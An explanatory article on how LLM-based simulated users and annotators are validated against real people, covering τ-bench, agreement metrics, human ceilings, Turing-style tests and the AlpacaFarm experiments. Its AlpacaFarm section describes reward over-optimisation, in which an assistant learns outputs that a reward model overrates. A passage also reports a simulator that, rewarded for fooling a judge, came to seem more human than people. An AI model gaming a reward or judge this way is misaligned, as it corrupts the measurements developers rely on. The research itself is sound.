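# How simulated users are validated against real people in AI development

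## What simulated users do and what it means to validate them

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a program that uses or judges an AI system in place of a person. Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, date the idea's rise to the mid-1990s, when builders of spoken dialogue systems found real conversations too slow and expensive to collect. Those early simulators used rules and simple statistics. Today a simulated user is usually a large language model instructed to act as a customer, a student or a shopper, and AI developers use it to test and train their systems. Validating a simulated user means finding out whether the results it produces would also hold for real people.

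The standard example comes from customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents (an agent being the AI system under test) by having a language model play the customer. In one retail task, the model gets a short paragraph of instructions for playing a customer called Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both figures. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent doesn't see these instructions. It has the shop's written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders, and it has to find out what Davis wants by talking to her. The model playing Davis sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

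When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a script compares the shop's database with the single correct end state. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle, refund the right credit card, and change nothing else. It should also have told Davis the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes or fails each task, and its success rate is the average over 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

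Developers want to use that rate to predict how the agent will do with customers, which works only to the extent that the simulated Davis behaves like a real customer. If the model playing her gives her order number before the agent asks, accepts the first offer, or leaves out the chair, the agent faces a different task from the one a person would have given it.

### Two roles and two uses

The simulated customer in τ-bench only produces the user's turns, and a script does the grading. Other set-ups ask the model for a judgment, such as which of two answers is better or how many points out of ten a tutor deserves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks the two roles separately, which seems right because a model could write a convincing complaint and then give the agent top marks.

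Either role can serve evaluation or training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. A simulated user can supply the conversation, the score or both. The scoring role is more common than it looks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, developers collect people's choices between answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then use it to score the assistant. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, count the reward model as a user simulator, although it never plays a user's turn. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, take a similar view of the language-model judges that grade chatbots.

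Bernard (2024) argues in *Leveraging User Simulation to Develop and Evaluate Conversational Information Access Agents* that evaluation and training need different kinds of simulators. For evaluation, the simulator should imitate people closely, including their bad conversational habits, and preferably have adjustable traits (patience, cooperativeness) that help explain a result. For training, Bernard considers fluent and varied wording less important than content. That was reasonable for systems that learned from structured summaries of what the user meant. It is less obviously right for agents that learn from raw text, because training only on tidy, complete sentences doesn't prepare them for anything else. A flaw in the simulator spoils a measurement during evaluation, but during training the agent may learn to depend on the flaw.

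### Why developers use them

Simulated users cost much less than real people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid about $10,000 for 909 conversations between crowdworkers and AI assistants, or roughly $11 each, and a conversation typically took more than 20 minutes. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) put the cost of simulating the user's side of a customer-service conversation at between $0.006 and $0.18, depending on the model. The difference adds up in training, which uses many conversations. Jain and Sandhu give the example of one pass of training with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts, which costs about $1,100 with one of the cheaper adequate simulators. At the rates Dou and colleagues paid, using people would cost about $700,000 and require over 21,000 hours of their time.

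A simulated user can also repeat a conversation with no memory of the earlier attempt, which a real person cannot do. τ-bench repeats each task to check whether the agent succeeds every time or just once. Developers can also test two versions of an agent on exactly the same simulated customers, months apart.

Simulated users are now in routine use. Ni and colleagues survey their use in recommendation, education and interface testing, and new benchmarks with simulated customers continue to appear, including *T1-Bench* (2026). *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, lists seven recent training methods that rely on some model of the user. Checks against people have not kept pace. According to the same survey, most of these methods measure their simulators against other prompted models or against language-model judges, which are themselves simulators,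 so a reported improvement may only bring the simulator closer to the judge. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues make a similar complaint about agent benchmarks in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score considerably. When Jain and Sandhu kept the agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, the agent's average score moved by as much as 15.2 percentage points.

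### Three kinds of validity

Balog and Zhai define validity as agreement between simulated behaviour and real users' observed behaviour in similar contexts. This definition covers several properties, and a simulator can have some of them without the others.

*Label-level validity* is how often a simulated user's judgment or next action matches a person's, item by item. Researchers measure it by giving both the same answer to judge, or the same moment in a shopping session, and counting the matches.

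*Behavioural fidelity* is how closely simulated conversations or sessions resemble those of real users. A faithful simulation of a single user keeps that person's goal, constraints and manner. In a faithful simulation of a population, users complain, ramble and give up about as often as real ones do. Matching the average is not enough, because a simulation can do so and still misrepresent how much people vary. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews evidence that synthetic averages can resemble human ones while the spread of answers and the differences between subgroups do not.

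*Downstream validity* is whether conclusions drawn with simulated users hold for real people, and whether systems trained with simulated users work for real people. In evaluation, it consists of outcome calibration (whether an agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people) and ranking agreement (whether competing agents rank in the same order with both). In training, it is whether the finished system serves people better.

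Authors use different terms for validation. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) borrow two from psychological testing. They use "content validity" to mean that simulated dialogues resemble real ones, and "concurrent validity" to mean that simulated and real users lead to the same evaluation result. They object that researchers often check only concurrent validity.

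An invented example shows how much these can differ. Two agents, A and B, each handle 100 conversations, and real customers approve of 60 of A's and 70 of B's. A simulated user then judges the same 200 conversations. For B, it approves 66 of the 70 that people approved and 2 of the 30 that they rejected. For A, it approves all 60 that people approved but also 20 of the 40 that they rejected, perhaps because A apologises politely. It matches people's verdicts in 174 of 200 cases, which is fairly good label-level validity. But 24 of its 26 mistakes favour A, so it approves 80 of A's conversations and only 68 of B's, and a developer who trusted it would ship the wrong agent.

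A simulator can also rank agents correctly while behaving unlike people. Suppose a simulated customer writes 60 courteous words per message where people write 12, and two agents succeed with it 85% and 75% of the time, against 70% and 60% with people. Its success rates are 15 points too high, but it ranks the agents in the right order. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in practice. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, they scored six simulators on ranking agreement, population-level fidelity and fidelity to individual users, and none came first on all three.

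### Measuring agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. In the example of agents A and B, it is 174 of 200, or 87%. It can overrate a judge that doesn't distinguish good conversations from bad ones. A simulated user that approved everything would match people 65% of the time, because people approved of 130 of the 200 conversations.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. People approved 65% of the conversations and the simulated user approved 74%, so two judges approving at random at those rates would agree on 0.65 × 0.74 + 0.35 × 0.26 = 57.2% of them. Kappa is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess: (0.87 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.70. The judge that approves everything scores 0. A kappa of 0.70 would pass as good agreement in most papers, even though this simulator picked the wrong agent.

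Comparisons of whole systems call for other measures. Take four more invented agents:

| Agent | Success with people | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| W | 40% | 62% |
| X | 50% | 60% |
| Y | 60% | 75% |
| Z | 70% | 83% |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of numbers fit a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, we subtract each column's average from its figures, multiply the two differences in each row, and add up the products, which gives 390. We then divide by the square root of 500 × 358, where 500 and 358 are the two columns' sums of squared differences, and get about 0.92.

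*Spearman correlation* does the same with ranks instead of percentages. Simulated users rank W above X and people rank X above W, so W and X each differ by one rank, and the shortcut formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.80.

*Kendall's τ* (unrelated to the benchmark) is the number of pairs in the same order in both columns minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four agents make six pairs. Five are in the same order and one is not, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

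*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap. Here the gaps are 22, 10, 15 and 13 points, so the error is 15 points.

The same four rows give correlations of 0.92, 0.80 and 0.67, so a Pearson figure from one paper should not be compared directly with a Kendall figure from another. All three correlations also ignore a constant bias. Adding ten points to every simulated success rate would leave them unchanged but raise the mean absolute error to 25. The correlation also depends on what the data points are. Dou and colleagues compute correlations over single conversations, over 27 groups of conversations and over whole assistants. They prefer the groups because averaging reduces the noise in single ratings. That is sensible, but a high correlation between averages is little evidence of agreement on any one conversation.

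*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two distributions, so it is suitable for comparing populations. Suppose people complain after 50% of an agent's mistakes and simulated users after 10%. The midpoint is 30% complaining and 70% not. The people's distribution diverges from that midpoint by 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.126, and the simulated one by 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.168. The mean of these two values, about 0.147, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The older Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two distributions directly, and Pietquin and Hastie fault it because it has no upper limit and can change when the distributions are swapped. Such measures remain uncommon in the related literature on language models as survey respondents and experimental subjects. *Item-Mean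 Surrogates* (2026) classified papers on the subject and coded just eleven as reporting a distributional metric.

### The human ceiling

Interpreting any of these numbers requires knowing how well people agree with each other, because a simulated user cannot match two people who differ. People often agree rather poorly. Dou and colleagues had 34 pairs of crowdworkers in which both workers took the same maths problem to the same AI tutor. The two gave the tutor different ratings in 85.3% of the pairs, and in 35.3% only one of them reached the correct answer.

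The agreement between one group of people and another on the same task is the *human ceiling*, the best a simulator can be expected to reach. A simulated user that matches people's verdicts 72% of the time is close to the ceiling if people match each other 75% of the time, but far below it if they match each other 95% of the time. For mean absolute error and Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is better, the limit is a floor instead, because two samples of real customers will not complain at exactly the same rate.

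Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how closely real people match one another on the 0-to-100 index they used for simulators. They had three separate batches of people work through the same 165 τ-bench tasks and scored the batches against each other. People reached 92.7, and the best of 31 simulators reached 76.0. The relevant gap is therefore the roughly 17 points between that simulator and people, rather than the 24 points between it and a perfect score.

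A ceiling has to come from the same kind of comparison as the score beside it. A simulator that always gives the middle answer can be closer to the average of a hundred people than most of those people are, so it can appear to beat a ceiling that came from comparing individuals. The choice of people also matters. The 451 participants in the τ-bench study were crowdworkers playing customers from a script, with none of their own money at stake, so the human behavior in that comparison was also partly acted.

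### Four fields, four standards

Researchers in four fields study how to validate simulated users, and each field tends to use its own test. Dialogue researchers compare conversations to see whether the simulated user behaves like a person. Researchers working on learning from human feedback count how often its verdicts match people's. Recommender and search researchers test whether it chooses what people choose and ranks competing systems in the order people would. Human–computer interaction researchers ask when a simulated participant may replace a person at all, and *Synthetic TLX* (2026) urges that field to set standards for which user studies are safe to automate.

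These categories overlap. In dialogue research, Pietquin and Hastie already wanted one measure that would capture resemblance to real dialogues, predict a system's performance with real users, and assess the strategies a system learns from simulated users. They checked thirteen measures against eight such requirements, and none met all eight.

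## Dialogue research: a simulated user should behave like a person

An agent receives only a customer's messages, not their mood or motives, so dialogue researchers validate a simulated user by comparing what it writes with what people write. If a simulator were exactly as likely as real customers to complain, answer or hang up at every point in every possible conversation, any agent would have the same conversations with it as with people, equally often. The agent would then succeed at the same rate with both, and researchers wouldn't need to check success rates separately. They can also make the comparison before the agent is finished, because it requires only recordings of people using some earlier system. The comparison can also show what to fix, such as a simulated customer who never hangs up, whereas a success rate that is ten points too high could have many causes.

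No simulator comes close to meeting that condition, so researchers check particular behaviours and hope they have picked the ones that matter. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) still treats predicting a system's performance with real users as the ultimate measure of a simulator, and comparing behaviour as one of several partial checks. Only experiments can show whether more lifelike behaviour improves those predictions.

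### Booking flights in 2005

Much of the method goes back to *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005). The study used 697 recorded dialogues in which people booked flights, hotels and rental cars with four automated systems. Its simulated users produced only dialogue acts, which are labels for what a turn does ("provide origin city", "answer no"), rather than words. The simplest of the three simulators, the bigram model, chose the user's next act based only on the system's last act. The Levin model allowed only the kinds of reply that suited the system's question. The Pietquin model added a goal, such as a particular flight, and tied the replies to it.

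To test single turns, they gave each simulator a real dialogue up to some point and compared its next turn with the real caller's. *Precision* is the share of the simulator's acts that the caller also performed. *Recall* is the share of the caller's acts that the simulator predicted. In their sample dialogue, a caller asks to leave from Boston, but the system mishears this as Oslo and asks for the destination. The caller replies with two acts, saying no and repeating the origin city. If a simulated caller says no, then gives a destination and a departure date, one of its three acts is right, so precision is 33%. It predicted one of the caller's two acts, so recall is 50%. The F-measure combines them as 2 × 33 × 50 / (33 + 50), or about 40%.

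On dialogues not used to train the simulators, the bigram model reached 18% precision and 22% recall, the Levin model 38% and 32%, and the Pietquin model 40% and 33%. Even the best model missed two thirds of what callers did. Schatzmann and colleagues did not think anyone could say what score would count as realistic.

They then had each simulator hold 150 complete dialogues with a new booking system, and compared these with the recordings. Callers had behaved somewhat differently with each of the four original systems, so the spread between those systems served as a target range. The Pietquin model's average dialogue length was within two turns of the real average, but the lengths varied too little. Simulated callers made too few of the odd requests (a window seat, say) that the systems failed to understand. They also completed more bookings than people did and took longer to do so, perhaps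 because real callers hang up when things go slowly. The Pietquin model was the best at predicting single turns, but did worse than the Levin model on these completion measures.

Simple statistics were thus enough to tell simulated dialogues from real ones, but according to the paper, even a match on every statistic wouldn't guarantee a realistic dialogue. For example, a simulator that always hung up after the average number of turns would get a perfect score for average length.

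### What a good metric would have to do

Pietquin and Hastie based their list of eight requirements on this dissatisfaction. The table shows how they judged six of the thirteen measures. *SUPER* penalises a simulator for acts that real users never perform in a given context and for leaving out common ones, but tolerates some variation. The *Cramér–von Mises divergence* compares the distribution of scores that a system earns with simulated users to the distribution it earns with people. The last column refers to training a system on the simulator and then testing it on real users. Perplexity, explained below, measures how well a simulator predicts what real users did.

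| Requirement | Precision and recall | Perplexity | SUPER | Cramér–von Mises | Human judges | Trained system's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares simulated acts with real data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks whole sequences of acts | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Predicts a system's performance with people | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assesses strategies learned from the simulator | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
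| Copes with dialogues absent from the data | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives one number for ranking simulators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works for any task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Needs no human effort | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only after user tests |

Some of the entries are debatable. For instance, according to the survey's text, perplexity can measure how a simulator copes with new data, but the table indicates that it can't. Of the thirteen measures, five check whether acts come in a sensible order and five others predict how a system will do with people, but none does both. Training a system and trying it on people comes closest to what developers want to know, but it requires the user tests that the simulator was supposed to replace.

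### Predicting what real users write

Language models made it possible to compare actual wording. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, which for a simulated user is what real users wrote. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to giving every token in the text a probability of one in eight.

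In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator called UserLM on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. It learned to write the person's messages, given a short summary of what the person wanted. On a separate collection of conversations, the 8-billion-parameter version had a perplexity of 7.42, compared with 36.29 for Llama3-8b-Instruct, an assistant of the same size and family prompted to play the user. Lower perplexity means a model predicted the people's messages better.

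This is a large difference, but perplexity tests each message against a real conversation history. It can't reveal what happens when a simulator's own earlier messages pile up. Naous and colleagues therefore added six behavioural checks, three of which they could also apply to people's messages:

| Check | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
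| Words copied from the summary of the goal (lower is better) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation where the person did (F-measure) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| "Human-written" score from an AI-text detector | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original goal | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

In the test of role, the simulated user asks a quiz question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, dropped the role of asker and gave an answer more than 60% of the time. The lack of human figures matters here because a person who happened to know the answer might also give it, and a person whose request went nowhere might accept an offer of help with something else. A simulated user that scores 90% may therefore be more like a person than one with a perfect score.

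GPT-4o was a better assistant than GPT-4o-mini, but as a simulated user it was worse at staying in role, keeping to its goal and stopping at the right time. The 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant also predicted users' messages better than the 8-billion-parameter one, as measured by perplexity. This is probably because developers train assistants to be thorough, tidy and agreeable, and users often aren't. The abstract's claim that better assistants are worse simulators is too strong, since GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on the other three checks.

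Results from newer models support the weaker claim that a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, found that GPT-5 imitated users little better than an untrained model with 8 billion parameters, because GPT-5 wrote long, hedged messages that read like an assistant's. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, found that Claude Opus 5 was the strongest of the general-purpose models on two tests of simulated users, but their own 9-billion-parameter simulator, trained on human conversations, beat it on both.

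### Turing tests and classifiers

In a Turing test, a judge looks at a real and a simulated user and tries to pick the real one. The simulator passes if the judge does no better than chance. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators compared 156 pairs of sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments. The paper concludes that the two are generally indistinguishable, which is a little generous. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 40.5% to 51.6%, so annotators may be able to identify the real user almost 60% of the time.

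Annotators may also be bad at spotting the real user's reply. Wang and colleagues found that in most conditions a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so at least as well as people's majority vote. Language-model judges have weaknesses too, such as favouring whichever text comes first, so *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) presents every pair in both orders and allows a tie.

Several papers report *Turing distance*, which is how far the judge's accuracy is from 50%. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), another study of coding agents, a simulator prompted with only the user's goal scored 42.2 on single turns and 44.4 on whole sessions, with GPT-6 Luna as judge. Presumably the judge identified the real user 92.2% and 94.4% of the time, but a simulator that fooled the judge that often would get the same scores. Treating the two cases alike is defensible, because a message that seems more human than a person's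 own is also a poor imitation. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded a simulator for fooling a judge, and it learned to seem more human than real people, so they capped the reward. In their final test, 360 participants chose between real and simulated replies, and they picked the simulator's 57% of the time in chats with an assistant and 50% in Reddit discussions.

A judge who reads one pair at a time can also miss differences that show up only across thousands of conversations. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to simulate customers, using technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared the simulated chats with real ones, and the researchers converted their votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Real conversations scored 1111 for realism and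 the best simulator's scored 1103, practically a tie. But a classifier trained to distinguish the same simulator's conversations from real ones was right 97.7% of the time.

The gap might exist because each simulated conversation is plausible but the collection misrepresents customers, or because the classifier relied on something irrelevant. It might also come from the support worker's side of these conversations, which the simulator wrote too. When the simulator wrote only the customer's next message in a real chat, the classifier's accuracy fell to 77.9%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

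The same study suggests caution in using language models as judges. GPT-4o-mini rated the conversations it had written as the most coherent, above those of real customers, but the volunteers ranked the same conversations last for realism.

The 2005 result still holds in the era of language models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators with a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, which distinguished simulated users from real ones with 90.92% to 99.63% accuracy. However, the classifier used numerical summaries of behaviour that are much richer than a count of turns.

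### Imitating one particular person

A simulator can seem human without resembling the person it is meant to imitate. Tests of style or authorship therefore compare its writing with a specific user's. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, built 7,275 profiles from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each profile describes a person's habits as instructions with examples, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation. In their *Paired Trajectory Turing Test*, a simulated user pursues the same goal as the user in a real conversation, and a language model judges whether the two match in personality and mood, writing style, expertise, how they share information, and pacing. Unlike in a standard Turing test, the judge doesn't have to identify the human.

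Over 600 conversations, simulated users given only the goal matched the real person 24.2% of the time on average, and those given a profile matched 45.3% of the time. Both averages overstate the overall match because expertise matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. Excluding expertise, the averages fall to 6.9% and 33.3%. Writing style was the hardest to copy, matching 26.2% of the time even with a profile. Phan and colleagues have since outscored Claude Opus 5 by 13.4 points on this test.

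It is hard to say how good 45.3% is because Zhu and colleagues give no human ceiling. Measuring one would require the same person to have the same conversation twice. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, played both the user and the agent, and judged the result.

The study shows why describing a personality is a poor substitute for examples of real behaviour. When told it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 wrote stage directions, including sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o, given the same instruction, wrote that it was really upset. So two developers who give different models the same description of an unhappy customer may be testing their agents on simulated customers who behave very differently.

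### When several replies are reasonable

The main objection to all this is that a conversation has no single correct next turn. The caller whose "Boston" was misheard as "Oslo" could have corrected the mistake, missed it and named a destination, or hung up. Wang and colleagues add that even the same person in the same situation could say many different things. Pietquin and Hastie had already criticised precision and recall for penalising a simulator whenever it produces something sensible that isn't in the data.

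Suppose that of 100 callers in that situation, 60 correct the city, 30 miss the error and 10 hang up. A simulator that always corrects the city matches the recorded caller 60% of the time. One that chooses among the three responses at random, at the same rates as people, matches only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, so the more faithful simulator scores lower. A Turing test wouldn't expose the first simulator's flaw, because correcting the city is natural. But an agent tested on that simulator would never encounter a caller who misses the error, and might book flights from the wrong city.

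The objection is valid against counting matches, but a simulator should still resemble people as a group. Perplexity ranks the two simulators in this example correctly. If each reply is treated as a single item, the faithful simulator has a perplexity of about 2.5, while the other's is infinite because it assigns zero probability to what 40 of the callers did. Comparing whole distributions also works, and Liu and colleagues do this for eight features of users' messages, including the feedback users give, the emotions they express and the errors they make.

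Other researchers still compare the simulated user with a specific person, but score it less strictly. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user re-creates a real conversation, and a judge scores how faithful its behaviour is given what the assistant said this time, without requiring the original messages. After ten rounds of revising the user descriptions, the average score rose from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. This is a fairer test, but it relies on the judge to decide what the person would have done in a conversation that never took place.

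Recordings can't settle that, since they contain only what people did with the systems of the time, and a new agent will lead users into situations that nobody recorded. Google Research's *ConvApparel* tests a simulator in a situation missing from its training data. The researchers collected people's conversations with a good agent and a deliberately bad one, trained a simulator only on the conversations with the good agent, and then had it talk to the bad one. A simulator that has learned how people behave, and not just how satisfied customers write, should become about as frustrated as the real users did.

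## Research on learning from human feedback: a simulated user should judge as people do

Developers who train assistants on human feedback need a simulated user that chooses as a person would, but it usually doesn't have to sound like one. The simulated user replaces an *annotator*, a worker who reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. Researchers therefore judge it by label-level validity, which is how often it picks the answer that people pick.

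The reward model gives each answer a reward, R. Developers commonly fit it to these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)). If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, the probability is about 73%. Developers adjust the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the assistant to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. People only supply the choices, so a language model can replace them by choosing an answer from each of the same pairs.

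There is a good case for validating a simulated annotator by its labels alone. A simulated customer's messages matter because they affect what an agent does, but an annotator produces only labels. If a simulated annotator made exactly the choices that people would have made, developers could use its labels to fit the same reward model and train the same assistant. Exact agreement is too much to expect, but human annotators often disagree with each other too, and developers who hire them accept that. By this reasoning, if a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, developers have little reason to pay for another person.

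However, a model can match people that often and still choose differently. A 2023 experiment still shows most clearly why this matters, although its models are now long out of date.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* so that researchers could compare training methods without buying new human labels each time. They trained a small language model, LLaMA 7B, on example answers and had it write two answers to each of 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers chose between the two answers, for a total of about $3,000. Of 34 applicants, the team kept the 16 who agreed with the team's own choices on more than 70% of a set of test questions. They later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker may well have been clicking at random, but removing people because they disagree with a model makes the remaining group look more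 like the model.

Dubois and colleagues then built 13 simulated annotators, five from GPT-4, four from ChatGPT and four from an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs the model judged at once. The researchers told GPT-4 to prefer long answers in one prompt and short answers in another. They shuffled the order of the answers because the models tended to pick the first. ChatGPT sometimes replied that neither answer was better, so the researchers lowered the probability of words like "Neither" to force a choice.

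AlpacaFarm compared its pool of 13 simulated annotators with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The pool agreed with the majority 65% of the time, and another crowdworker agreed 66% of the time. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed 68% of the time. The pool also shared some of people's preferences. It chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people, and the answer containing a list 63% of the time, compared with 69%. The bias towards longer answers also matters in AlpacaEval, a later automatic evaluator. The pool's labels cost $12 per thousand, compared with $300 for crowdworkers' labels.

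The pool passed by the usual standard, since its 65% agreement was one point below the human ceiling. But before using its labels for training, Dubois and colleagues reversed 25% of them at random to imitate people's inconsistency. That would lower agreement to about 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

### Training on both kinds of label

For the second check, Dubois and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice. They trained models on simulated labels and had simulated annotators judge the results, then trained models on crowdworkers' labels and had crowdworkers judge those. They scored each system by its win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred the system's answer to Davinci003's.

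Four of the systems in the table learned from preferences. PPO is the reinforcement-learning method outlined above. Best-of-1024 writes 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Expert iteration trains a model on answers selected this way. Binary FeedME trains on the preferred answer from each pair, without a reward model. For the other systems, only the judges differ between the columns.

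| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA trained on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA trained on 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
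| LLaMA 7B, untrained | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Only two neighbouring pairs swap ranks: ChatGPT and PPO, and the two LLaMA models trained on example answers. This agreement in ranking is much better evidence than a percentage of matching labels, because developers will use the labels to choose a training method.

Still, the correlation of 0.98 makes the simulation look better than it is, because almost any judge could tell GPT-4 from an untrained LLaMA. Without the four models that Dubois and colleagues didn't train, the correlation is 0.94. That figure is based on only six systems, two of which weren't trained on preferences, and it would have fallen to 0.89 if one more pair of neighbouring systems had swapped ranks.

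The simulated win rates differed from the human ones by about 6 points on average. PPO lost to Davinci003 in simulation but beat it with human labels and judges. Dubois and colleagues also settled on a drift penalty ten times as large for training on human labels as for training on simulated ones. So a researcher could have used AlpacaFarm to pick PPO over expert iteration, but would have had to tune PPO again with human feedback.

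### Over-optimisation

A reward model only estimates what people like. As training raises the reward, the answers improve at first. Later, the reward keeps rising but people like the answers less, because the assistant has learned to produce things the reward model overrates. This is called over-optimisation. A simulator for studying training methods ought to reproduce it, since it determines when to stop training.

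Dubois and colleagues checked which simulated annotators judged as people do. The middle column below shows how inconsistent each source of labels was, measured by how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Inconsistency | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels reversed | 0.43 | Yes |
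| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% of labels reversed | – | Apparently, but less strongly |
| 13 simulated annotators, no reversals | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no reversals | 0.10 | No |

With the plain GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising, so a researcher relying on it would have trained for too long. They would also have concluded that best-of-1024 was much better than PPO, when people found the opposite. Yet this prompt matched crowdworkers' labels clearly more often than the noisy pool did, so selecting the annotator by agreement alone would have led to the wrong choice.

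Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. GPT-4 with a fixed prompt labels so consistently that a reward model can learn its preferences almost perfectly and make few mistakes. Noisy labels lead to more mistakes, so a method that picks the highest-reward answer out of 1,024 will tend to choose one whose reward is too high. Randomly reversing labels mattered more than variety among annotators, since 13 annotators without reversals didn't reproduce the effect.

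I would not read too much into the figure of 25%, though.

The researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. They fitted the simulator to a result they already had, so the match doesn't show that random inconsistency causes over-optimisation when people supply the labels. GPT-4 also judged the models trained on its own labels. It found no decline, but people might have.

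The noisy pool was bad at producing assistants that people liked. When crowdworkers judged models trained on simulated labels, PPO with the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% it started from. PPO with the plain GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and PPO with human labels 55%. The annotator that best reproduced the course of training on human labels was thus the worse one to train a product on. (Training on whole simulated conversations is a separate problem, because the simulated user then also decides what the assistant has to respond to.)

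### Random and systematic mistakes

AlpacaFarm reversed labels at random, which doesn't change which answer is preferred on average. If people prefer system A to system B 60% of the time, reversing a quarter of the labels lowers that figure to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, so the gap between the systems halves but A is still preferred overall.

Systematic mistakes can produce the same agreement rate as random ones. Suppose two simulated annotators each label the same 400 pairs of answers. In 100 of these pairs, a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one, and people always choose the short one. The first annotator makes 100 mistakes at random, 25 of them in these pairs and 75 in the other 300. The second always picks the long answer in these pairs and makes no mistakes in the rest. Both agree with people on 300 of the 400 pairs, or 75%.

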